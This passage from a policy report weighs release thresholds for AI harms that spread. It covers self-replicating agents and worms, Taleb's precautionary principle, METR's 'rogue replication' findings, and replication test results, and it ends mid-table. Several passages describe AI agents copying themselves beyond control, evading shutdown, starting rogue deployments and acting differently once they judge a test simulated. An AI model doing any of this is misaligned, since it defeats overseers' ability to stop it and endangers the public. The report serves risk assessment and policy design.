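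The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a stricter rule on escapes. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an "escape of the model weights" that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

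These laws have already influenced what companies write. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the California law and the European Code. The document is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", including cases where a model evades its developer's control. A model that had copied itself beyond OpenAI's reach would fit this definition. Anthropic also addresses legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so the omission of cyberattacks from its main policy does not mean it ignores them.

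### China and the proposed red lines

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, lists self-replication, acquiring outside resources and seeking power among the ways AI could escape human control. The document is guidance and sets no threshold. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, released a more specific framework that uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risk. In the accompanying tests, the laboratory assessed self-replication separately from cyberattacks and persuasion.

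Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on stronger language at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The group, which included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed red lines, the first of which was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This is the clearest proposal for a rule based on self-propagation rather than severity, because it applies however little harm the copies do. The group's red line on cyberattacks covers only those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

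In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits on AI by the end of 2026. Their statement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, does not list the limits, because its organizers wanted governments to negotiate them. The accompanying material includes self-replication without human authorization among its examples.

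The Beijing wording would be hard to apply. In a test, one open-weight model has already copied itself across four machines after a single instruction from a researcher. If that instruction counts as human approval and assistance, the red line would not cover a model that copies itself after the same instruction from a criminal. If it does not count, a model that anyone can download has already crossed the red line.

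## Should a harm that spreads face a stricter threshold than a bounded harm of equal expected size?

The fact that a harm spreads is, by itself, a weak reason to accept less risk from it than from a bounded harm of equal expected size. It is a better reason to add safeguards at a lower level of model ability, because a small error in an estimate can make the harm look much smaller than it is. The case for also accepting less risk depends on ruin and irreversibility, which only some spreading harms involve.

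### When one outcome ends the game

Taleb and colleagues defend a version of the precautionary principle that requires an action's proponents to show it is safe if it might cause severe harm worldwide and scientists are not nearly certain of its safety. They apply the principle only to harms that are systemic rather than local and could end in "total irreversible ruin", such as human extinction.

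An average can look good even when almost everyone who takes the gamble loses everything. If many gamblers repeatedly stake all their money on a coin toss that either triples it or loses it, each toss raises their average wealth by half. After ten tosses, the average is about 58 times the original stake. But all of that money belongs to the one gambler in 1,024 who won every toss, while the other 1,023 have nothing left and cannot play again.

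A society whose economy grows by 2 percent a year might face either of two threats. The first destroys 0.1 percent of its wealth every year, and the second has a 0.1 percent chance each year of destroying everything for good. The expected loss is the same, and so is the growth of average wealth. After 1,000 years, a society facing the first threat is certain to be far richer than it is today, while one facing the second has a 63 percent chance of no longer existing.

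Taleb and colleagues give the example of a one in 10,000 chance of ruin. Anyone who accepts that risk once, because it may seem reasonable for a single gamble, has the same reason to accept it again, and if the odds never change, ruin eventually becomes almost certain. In AI, each new model could be another gamble. If developers released 100 models a year and each carried this risk, the chance of ruin would be about 1 percent in a year and nearly 10 percent in a decade. Limiting the risk from each model is therefore not enough if the number of models keeps growing.

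This conclusion depends on the risk staying the same with each release. If the risk started at one in 10,000 and developers learned quickly enough to halve it with every release, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so any real chance of ruin outweighs any benefit. But a ban can also raise the chance of ruin, for instance if the banned models would have helped stop a pandemic. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, and the calculation can't decide between them. Taleb and colleagues avoid banning everything by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations of a kind that the Earth has survived trillions of times. This is sensible, but judging which risks from a new technology are close enough to zero requires the kind of estimate that the principle was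 meant to replace.

### Few spreading harms are ruinous

The argument from ruin gives no reason to treat most computer worms differently from sabotage. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from a worst-case version of the 2017 worms at $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Even the Black Death, the deadliest epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's list, did not end humanity.

Taleb and colleagues would answer that history cannot contain an example of total ruin, because nobody would be left to record it. This is a good reply when there is a plausible mechanism for ruin, as there may be with mirror bacteria. But the lack of past examples is not evidence that such a mechanism exists.

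Critics made a similar complaint about the paper's main example, genetically modified (GM) crops. Taleb and colleagues applied the principle to these crops because they can spread uncontrollably and cross with wild plants. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) objected that genetically modified organisms are not a meaningful category of risk. In Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, Ropeik accepted the logic of the principle but found the case for catastrophe largely speculative. Parrott Lab, a research group at the University of Georgia, said the paper ignored biological constraints. By its account, a catastrophe would require modified genes to move into other crops, farmers everywhere to plant the result, and a new disease to then destroy it.

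Taleb dismissed many such points as the "carpenter fallacy", the mistake of assuming that someone who knows how a thing is built is an expert on its risks. The statistician Gelman (2015) liked this reply and was generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective. The reply is fair when the task is calculating odds, but whether a crop or an AI worm could spread far enough to cause ruin is a question about biology or computer security, and the principle doesn't apply until somebody has answered it.

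Taleb and colleagues think analysts can tell whether a risk is systemic from how connected the system is, without knowing the details. NotPetya is a counterexample, because the worm could not jump between separate networks even though the Internet connects most of the world's computers.

The complaint about categories also applies to AI. "Capabilities that can spread" could include writing a joke that people forward as well as designing a virus. A strict rule for the whole category would mainly restrict harmless cases.

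Taleb and colleagues also do not rely on spread alone. They would leave small amounts of nuclear energy to ordinary risk management because the harm stays local, but would apply the precautionary principle to large amounts. Their position implies that a bounded harm can require the strictest treatment at a large enough scale.

### Uncertainty about the rate of spread

Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about a scientific model should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. A similar argument applies to a harm that spreads, even when ruin is impossible.

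In the earlier example of a worm and a million vulnerable computers, a release infects 10 machines on average if the reproduction number (R) is exactly 0.9. Suppose R is instead equally likely to be 20 percent lower (0.72) or 20 percent higher (1.08), so that its average is still 0.9. A release then infects an average of about 4 machines if R is 0.72 and 21,000 if R is 1.08, so the expected number is about 10,500. Uncertainty about R has made the expected harm about a thousand times larger. If a fraud gang is equally likely to find 20 percent more or 20 percent fewer victims than expected, the two errors cancel out and the expected harm stays the same.

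When R is well above 1, uncertainty about it lowers the expected number of infections. At R = 2, a release infects 635,000 machines on average. If R is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, the expected number falls to about 568,000, because the worm runs out of new machines to infect. Uncertainty about R is therefore a reason for extra caution mainly when the best estimate is below 1 or only slightly above it.

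The best reply is that a careful estimate of expected harm already includes this uncertainty. The error is using only the best guess for R. An analyst who averages over the possible values gets 10,500 machines and needs no special rule for worms.

This reply answers the case for a stricter risk threshold, but not the case for a stricter capability threshold, which developers use in place of a full estimate of risk. If they base the capability threshold on what a model would most likely do, they will set it too high for a harm that would probably die out but could become an epidemic.

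### Harms that nobody can undo

A harm that nobody can stop is a reason to delay a model's release, even when a harm that somebody can stop has the same expected size. Suppose a model would bring $100 million in benefits a year for ten years, but releasing it has a 10 percent chance of causing $8 billion in losses. In one version, the losses come from an outbreak that nobody can stop. In the other, they come from frauds that cost $800 million a year for ten years unless the developer withdraws the model. If nobody intervenes, the expected loss is $800 million in both versions.

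The developer can release the model now or test it for a year first. Assume that either choice would reveal the problem by the end of that year, and that the developer would then cancel or withdraw the model if doing so would help. The table shows the expected benefit minus the expected loss:

| Kind of loss | Release now | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| An outbreak that nobody can stop | $200 million | $810 million |
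| Frauds that end if the developer withdraws the model | $830 million | $810 million |

Testing first is far better if the harm cannot be stopped, and slightly worse if it can. Koessler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, calling it prudent to have a larger margin of safety for harms that are more consequential and irreversible.

But irreversibility and spread are different properties. A bomb does bounded harm, yet nobody can revive its victims, while a security update can protect a computer against a worm, which spreads. If a model's weights are public, its developer cannot withdraw it, so even the frauds in the example would belong in the first row. The benefit of waiting also depends on learning something. If a year of laboratory tests revealed nothing about R, the developer would have given up a year of benefits.

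Under a rule based on irreversibility, the threshold would therefore depend on whether anyone could stop the harm after it began, and spread is one reason they might not be able to.

### One scale for every harm

Koessler and colleagues' case for risk thresholds is also a case against a special rule for harms that spread, though they do not discuss spread directly. A risk threshold can use the same units for every danger, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, so companies can divide their safety resources consistently. If they instead choose a capability threshold separately for each danger, they may accidentally accept more risk from autonomous models, for example, than from persuasive ones.

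If a regulator measures both worms and sabotage by expected damage, the estimate for a worm already includes every machine it is expected to infect, so a stricter limit for worms would count their spread twice. If the limit for worms were ten times stricter than the limit for sabotage, a company might spend its budget preventing $10 million in expected losses from worms when it could have prevented $50 million from sabotage, leaving the public $40 million worse off.

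A single scale can still be stricter about large disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which the permitted probability falls faster than the number of deaths rises:

| Deaths in one year | Highest permitted probability per year | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

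A rule that is stricter for larger single events would treat a possible pandemic more strictly than a series of small poisonings with the same expected death toll, but no more strictly than an equally deadly explosion. Taleb and colleagues give a reason for such a rule when they observe that a big stone injures a person more than pebbles of the same total weight thrown one after another. Similarly, a city's hospitals might cope with 1,000 injured people over a year but not in one night.

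The main weakness of a single scale is that estimates are least reliable where spread matters most. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk estimates are poor, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. They also report that even older industries have not agreed on how much risk to tolerate. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

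They also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Low estimates are much easier to produce when a harm spreads. In the worm example, lowering the assumed R from 1.08 to 0.98, a change of about 9 percent, cuts the expected number of infected machines from 21,000 to 50. A regulator would find it very hard to show that the lower value was wrong. If a company understated the number of fraud victims by 9 percent, its estimate of the losses would fall by only 9 percent.

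An extra margin for this kind of error would correct the estimate without adding weight to the harm, so it would not count spread twice. It should be large when R might be close to 1, and could shrink if better tests showed that R was far below 1. Bounded harms need a margin too, since nobody knows how many criminals will use a new model, but an error in that number changes the estimated harm only in proportion.

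### Bounded harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that we can safely judge bounded harms one at a time. It contrasts decisive catastrophes, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a thought experiment set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have left the world fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A regulator who assessed each earlier harm separately might have found them all tolerable.

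Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how such harms could make each other worse. Some reduce a society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, frequent attacks use up money and staff, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what to do. Bales compares this to the Covid pandemic in Britain, when the health system had little spare capacity during the peaks.

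If harms interact, the worst damage that one use can do depends on what other harms have occurred. A fraud that costs its victim $20,000 in a stable country may ruin the same person in a country where the banks have failed. The inequality for bounded harm, H ≤ N × h, still holds if h is the worst damage from one use under any conditions, but the limit may then be too high to be useful.

Neither paper estimates how likely such a collapse is. Bales argues only that it is plausible enough to explore, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. But connections can also spread remedies, as when a company sends a security update to millions of computers. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting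 effects, and replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring. That may be true, but a regulator cannot base a threshold on effects that nobody yet measures.

These accounts also involve harm that spreads. Bales describes a possible feedback loop in which disinformation damages society and raises unemployment, unemployment alienates people, and alienated people become more susceptible to disinformation. Bales notes that such loops are most worrying when the effect fades slowly or not at all from one round to the next. In those cases R, the ratio of the harm in one round to the harm in the round before, is close to 1 or above it, so the total harm could be many times the original harm.

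A group of bounded harms can therefore behave like a self-propagating one, even though no single AI capability spreads. Testing a model would not reveal this, because the feedback comes from the society around it. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks and, for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data. A capability threshold fits the first approach much better than the second.

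### Severity and persistence

Some classifications sort harms by their outcomes instead of by whether they spread. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, placed 12 scenarios for loss of control over AI on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. From these scenarios they derived three degrees:

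- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They use "bounded" differently from this report. If an AI system copied itself across the world, did great damage and was finally stopped, they would call the event bounded, even though the harm was self-propagating.

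Severity and persistence are closer than spread to what people ultimately care about. A worm that defenders can easily remove is less worrying than a bounded harm that continues for decades. But persistence doesn't account for speed. The Slammer worm was easy to block, but it had already reached nearly every vulnerable machine by the time defenders blocked it.

Both scales also describe events that have already begun, so a developer can only guess at the ratings before a release. A test on a closed network can show before release whether a model's copies make further copies. That makes the ability to spread a useful warning sign, even if severity and persistence are what matter in the end.

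A classification that leaves out spread can also produce odd results. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, such as intent and whether causes lead to effects linearly. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons share one entry, which describes their risk as linear and their consequences as mostly confined to those directly involved. That description is wrong for a contagious pathogen, because its victims can infect people who had no connection with the attack.

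### Is replication itself the harm?

A special threshold for AI systems that copy themselves makes sense only if the copying does harm or makes other harms worse. Copying alone can be harmful, as when the Morris worm and Slammer overloaded computers and networks. But the computing power that AI copies could take from household devices may not be worth much. By the earlier estimate, renting as much as two million such devices provide would cost an attacker roughly $1 million a year, so most of the harm would have to come from what the copies did.

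METR examined this danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication", meaning AI agents that multiply outside human control. According to Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barriers to such agents reaching a large scale, possibly the equivalent of millions of people. They could earn money from email scams against businesses and get computing power without a legal identity. PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, reports that METR thought authorities probably could not shut down well-hidden groups of agents. METR still gave a specific threshold for rogue replication a lower priority than tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

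Earlier that year, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) had argued that people were neglecting the threat. Segerie thought that an AI system able to pay for its own computers, hide and adapt would be almost impossible to eradicate, because it could spread again from a single surviving copy. Competition would then favour copies that were good at preserving themselves. Segerie estimated a 60 percent chance that this would lead to a gradual, irreversible loss of control, and called for a nonproliferation treaty.

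Segerie imagines a GPU that costs $1 an hour and expects something like exponential growth once an AI system can steadily earn that much. But a copy that earns exactly $1 an hour earns only enough to keep itself running. If starting another copy takes a week's rent in advance, or $168, a copy that earns $1.10 an hour needs 70 days to save the money, while one that earns $2 an hour needs a week. Growth would depend on how much profit each copy makes and whether the copy survives long enough to spend that profit.

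A commenter on Segerie's post took the opposite view, arguing that escaped agents would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade shutdown. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. Meanwhile, companies and governments would be giving millions of other AI systems access to sensitive work, where a misaligned system could do more damage. The commenter added that researchers had introduced autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than the dangers it roughly tracked.

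METR's 2026 study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gives this reply some support. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, another automated summary, says the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust against shutdown attempts. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training that rewards models for solving problems aggressively and by any means. An agent inside an AI company already has powerful computers nearby, so it can skip the hardest parts of spreading across the Internet.

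However, the reply mostly concerns AI systems that escape and pursue their own aims. A criminal who releases an AI worm needs it only to spread faster than defenders remove it, not to keep up with the leading companies. The 2026 experiments also make this kind of replication look much closer than it did in 2024.

Replication is therefore best treated as a multiplier on the damage each copy can do. A million copies do $10 million of damage if each does $10, but $10 billion if each does $10,000. A threshold for replication alone would treat these two models alike, while separate thresholds for replication and damage could miss a model that falls just short of both. Whoever controls the copies can also make them more harmful after release, as with a worm's payload.

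## What could a threshold for spreading capabilities measure?

Published thresholds measure whether a model has skills that could start an outbreak, but nobody appears to have published one for how fast the outbreak would grow. Of the two most detailed proposals, one measures whether an AI agent can support and copy itself, and the other measures whether AI enables ordinary hackers to write the exploits a large worm needs.

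### An agent that can pay for its own copies

The first proposal came from ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. Beth Barnes described the team's general plan in the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. The team would work out the most plausible way a system could cause a catastrophe, identify the capabilities the system would need, and design a concrete test for them. If companies agreed in advance on what to do when a model passed, each would have less reason to fear that the others would do something dangerous.

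Hjalmar Wijk (2023), in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, tried to define such a threshold, and called the result a rough attempt rather than the team's official view. Suppose someone sets up an agent in an unmonitored data centre, with internet access, a copy of its own weights and software, and a modest amount of money. The agent reaches the threshold if it can do the following without human help:

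- earn more than it costs to run
- buy more computing power with the money
- install itself there and fix any problems
- adapt to changes, such as a website closing or a bank tightening its checks
- start new copies with roughly the resources it had itself.

The last condition makes this a test of spread, because a copy that starts with what its parent had should be able to produce another copy, so the chain can continue. The threshold therefore comes close to requiring a reproduction number (R) of at least 1, as long as nobody removes the copies.

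The agent only has to show that it could plausibly survive a determined effort to shut it down, either because it is hard to detect or because it can get computing power in several ways. It also has to cope with changes that might happen within a year, but not with every bank demanding to see its customers in person. When a realistic test would be illegal or unsafe, the testers assume favourable conditions. The agent only has to make a few copies of itself, and the testers assume that it could go on to make many.

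These allowances make the threshold cautious, since an agent could reach it in a laboratory and still fail outside it. Wijk thought no laboratory could directly test whether an agent would avoid shutdown or accumulate billions of dollars. Even the easier test would be expensive and require many judgement calls, so the proposal includes two lists of simpler tasks.

Almost any agent above the threshold could do the tasks on the first list, such as opening an email account or installing an old language model. Failing them is good evidence that an agent is below the threshold, but passing them all is only weak evidence that it is above. The second list is harder and includes building a booking website worth about $2,000 to a client. A developer could promise that no agent built on its models would pass more than, say, half of a set of tasks at that level.

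Anthropic's 2023 policy used a similar rule, which current models would almost certainly trigger. Yet nobody has confirmed that a model has copied itself outside a test. Such task lists can give early warning, as their designers intended, but they don't show how close the danger is.

According to METR, ARC Evals was also exploring standards that, once a model passed, would require better protection against theft, monitoring for unintended actions, and alignment.

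*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) used a simpler measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimated that autonomous replication would require a model to complete tasks that take weeks. At the time, GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, a figure that is now out of date. The weeks-long estimate fits only some kinds of replication. An agent that has to earn money and hide from the authorities may need to manage long projects. But in the Palisade experiment, a small open-weight model broke into three easily hacked servers in turn and copied itself to each in less than three hours.

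### Exploits in the hands of ordinary hackers

Halstead and Righetti chose a threshold based on people using AI as a tool. A model reaches it if a study finds that access to the model enables 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an "elite exploit" with three months of full-time effort. Elite exploits are rare, work without the victim clicking anything, and were behind WannaCry and NotPetya. They must let an attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges and work against more than 10 million systems.

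Survey respondents estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 hackers have this level of skill, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people.

This threshold measures a step that comes before any self-propagating harm and that Halstead and Righetti consider the main bottleneck for worms. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and that price would collapse if tens of thousands of hackers could write one. But such exploits may be getting less scarce. A preliminary count found about four in real attacks from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone, though an AI model did the analysis and no outsider has checked it.

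Their risk model divides possible attackers into five groups. For each group, it multiplies the chance that the group is able to launch a worm that damages data by the chance that at least one member would be willing to do so within a year. It then combines the groups:

expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage per attack

The model counts only the first major attack each year, because that attack could prompt better defences or inspire imitators. Each cell in the table gives Halstead and Righetti's own estimate, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's. Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

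| Group | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% | 99%, 90%, 99% |
| Lone professional | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% | 85%, 85%, 99% |
| Team of 10 | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% | 4%, 60%, 90% |
| State team of 100 | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% | 4%, 57%, 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% | 3%, 35%, 5% |

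In all three sets of estimates, lone hackers are willing but lack the ability. AI could therefore raise the risk a great deal by giving them that ability, even if nobody's motives change.

Multiplying Halstead and Righetti's figures gives about a 4 percent chance each year that someone launches such a worm, with states accounting for nearly all of it. If AI raised lone professionals' chance of writing an elite exploit to 25 percent and changed nothing else, the total would rise only to about 6 percent, because they would probably still fail to build the rest of the worm. If AI could do that part as well, the total would be about 25 percent. For a worm that does $10 billion in damage, the added expected loss would be about $160 million a year in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

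The size of the risk therefore depends heavily on whether an AI system that can write exploits can also write worms. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, because both tasks draw on general programming ability. Evidence from 2017 is mixed on how hard it is for people to write worms. WannaCry was full of errors even though state hackers wrote it. But EternalRocks, a worm released a month after the Shadow Brokers leak, used seven of the leaked tools, compared with WannaCry's two. It had no destructive payload, and it is unclear how many people built it or how skilled they were.

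Like the model, this calculation treats everyone in a group as equally able, so 25 percent is the chance that the whole group can write exploits. In reality, if a quarter of 10,000 hackers could write them, an attack would need only one of those hackers to be willing and able to finish the worm. Halstead and Righetti say they should probably have included the number of people in each group as a separate factor. The model may also overstate the risk, because it assumes that AI does not help defenders. By default, it also assumes that developers release the AI's weights without safeguards.

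With these assumptions, reaching the threshold adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm, with wide margins of error. Halstead and Righetti also asked people to estimate the risk directly. The median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Estimated total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In their summary, Halstead and Righetti put the overall risk increase at three- to fivefold.

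They do not say how much added risk is acceptable. The 25 percent and three-month figures define a scenario whose risk they could estimate. They did not derive either figure from a limit on tolerable harm, which is how Koessler and colleagues recommend setting capability thresholds.

### The people behind the numbers

The first wave of the survey had 21 respondents and the second had 17. Thirteen in each wave were superforecasters, so only eight experts took part in the first wave and four in the second. Halstead and Righetti recruited the experts because they were easy to reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents never discussed their answers. Nobody will be able to score most of the forecasts, because they concern what would happen if AI reached a certain level.

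The respondents agreed fairly well that exploits are the hard part but disagreed about who would attack. Halstead and Righetti gave a 4 percent yearly chance that any team of about ten experienced hackers would be willing to attack, whereas the median superforecaster gave a 90 percent chance. Opinions also varied within each group. Some experts gave mid-level states such as North Korea a 1 to 5 percent chance of being able to write an elite exploit, while several others gave them more than 50 percent. Respondents also disagreed about how much different release rules would help.

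Some of these estimates fit the historical record poorly. The median expert thought the leading cyber powers were almost certainly able to launch a data-damaging worm, and gave a 35 percent chance each year that at least one would be willing. At those rates, the chance of six years without an attack would be about 10 percent. Johansmeyer's dataset contains no major worm from 2018 to 2023, even though Russia was at war in Ukraine for part of that time. Halstead and Righetti's estimate of 3 percent fits that record much better.

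The survey's agreement with Halstead and Righetti is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they moved their own estimates towards the respondents' where they found the evidence on a group's abilities ambiguous.

The median expert expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts now look conservative, because both predate Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. They did not think AI had reached the threshold when they wrote, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they could not rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would reach it. Their threshold therefore depends on both what a model can do and who can use it.

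### Testing the parts or the whole

The Fudan study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that AI had passed a red line, but a month later Black and colleagues found no credible threat. The findings differ partly because the Fudan team tested a whole task, while Black and colleagues scored the parts of replication separately. However, the Fudan agents already had access to the target, so their task left out some of the parts that Black and colleagues found hardest.

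*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also measures success at the whole task. It defines the risk as the rate at which an agent notices a problem such as an overloaded server, copies itself and restores the service. This avoids guessing how success on separate parts combines, but it gives little warning before an agent can do the whole task.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 left no working copy in any of the 85 runs it did not refuse. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of its runs. Scores on individual steps of the task can give early warning of such a change. One small Qwen model took control of the server in 36 percent of runs but never left a working copy. Its successor, the same size, took control in 81 percent and left a copy in 13 percent.

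Even a score of zero does not show that R is below 1. After 85 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. At that rate, a copy that made 29 attempts would produce one new copy on average.

A model's failure at one part of self-replication is reassuring only if an agent cannot avoid that part. The models that Black and colleagues tested failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies use, which would make it hard for an agent to open a bank account without a human accomplice. But an agent that breaks into other people's computers does not need a bank account to pay for them. Wijk allowed for this by separating the tasks that nearly every replicating agent could do from those that some could avoid.

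The exploit threshold has the same weakness. Halstead and Righetti list worms that might do comparable damage without an elite exploit, including worms that combine many weaker exploits or change their own code after release, and note that AI might make these possible earlier. The adaptive worm that the Toronto researchers tested worked out its own attacks and sometimes rewrote its code, so a model could fall below the exploit threshold and still run a worm.

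A model may also fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. If a policy defines an ability as a score on particular tests, that model counts as safe by definition. Defining the ability separately, and treating the tests as evidence of it, lets evaluators discover that the tests were too weak.

### Defenders and second generations

A threshold for a spreading harm should reflect how quickly copies are removed, but most tests leave this out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) is a partial exception because it added a test in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent has started. This is closer to a hostile environment, though a person looking for copies would be harder to deal with. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, grades a model's abilities to persist and to replicate separately. It combines the results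 into an "R-score", which measures general skill at replication and is unrelated to the reproduction number.

More realistic tests can be dangerous, as the July 2026 break-ins showed. According to Axios, Anthropic reported its own break-ins after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Simulations are safer, but their results are harder to interpret. When Anthropic re-created one of its incidents in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often than the original model had, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about what the results implied for real systems.

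Most tests also stop after the first copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 19 percent for making a working copy of itself, but 6 percent when it also had to launch its successor's attack. The model would therefore exceed a 10 percent threshold only if a working copy alone counted as success.

Measuring only the first generation of copies can overestimate or underestimate how well later ones spread. Later copies may do worse because they run on a weaker model, as Claude Opus 4.6's would, or better because they learn from notes that earlier copies left, as in Anthropic's experiment with small models.

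*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a success rate is not enough, because it doesn't measure how many copies an agent makes. An agent that makes one copy and an agent that makes 20 both count as successes, but the second could start a far larger outbreak. The study also counts the copies and records how often an agent makes more than its task requires. This comes closer to measuring R, although it counts only the copies that the original agent makes.

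### Has anyone proposed a limit on R?

No company, government or researcher appears to have published a release threshold stated as a value of R or a doubling time. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October study of household devices aims to keep unauthorized replication "subcritical" (R below 1). This goal applies to society's defences and does not set the level of model ability that should trigger safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 compared the speed of a harm with the speed of alarms but gave no number.

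R is hard to use as a threshold partly because it depends on things a developer does not control. *AgentWorm* (2026) estimates an R of 21 to 32 for an attack that spreads between AI agents, assuming that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that people clean up 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. If people cleaned up half of them per cycle, the same formula would give an R of 2.1 to 3.2. A developer could therefore meet a limit on R by assuming faster cleanup, without making agents any harder to infect.

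Keeping R below 1 might also not be enough. Cadotte considers a company whose agents are allowed to copy themselves but occasionally produce an unauthorized copy. If the number of new escapes in each generation stays constant, the number of unauthorized copies settles at:

unauthorized copies = new escapes per generation / (1 − R)

With 100 escapes per generation and an R of 0.9, about 1,000 unauthorized copies exist at any one time. Each escaped copy's lineage eventually dies out, but new escapes replace it. If the authorized population keeps growing and escapes grow with it, the number of unauthorized copies has no limit.

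Changing the defences can also cause growth. Suppose there are two types of replicator. Under one set of defences, each replicator of the first type leaves two of the second type, and the second type leaves none. Under another set, each replicator of the second type leaves two of the first, and the first type leaves none. Either set alone wipes out the population within two generations, so testing them separately would miss that the population can double every generation if defenders alternate between them.

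A population can also become more dangerous without any agent changing its behavior. In another of Cadotte's examples, nine agents each have a 1 percent chance of producing an unauthorized copy, and the tenth has a 51 percent chance. The average is 6 percent, well below a limit of 11 percent. If the risky agent and its descendants each leave two successors while the others leave one, the average rises above 16 percent after two generations.

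These results come from mathematical models, and Cadotte does not claim that today's agents evolve this way. To apply them, a developer would need to know how often its agents copy themselves, how often a copy escapes and what each copy inherits. Cadotte says that checking the models' assumptions for real agents is an open problem.

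## Which release rules still work when a harm can spread?

Safeguards on an AI model can limit a bounded harm even after the first misuse, but most cannot stop a worm once someone has released it. A release rule for harms that spread must therefore prevent the first harmful use or give defenders time to prepare for it. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible and makes prevention much harder, but it also helps defenders who have no other access to a capable model.

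### Before and after the first harmful use

A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit misuse in several ways:

| Safeguard | Before the first harmful use | After it, for fraud with a chatbot | After it, for a worm already released |
|---|---|---|---|
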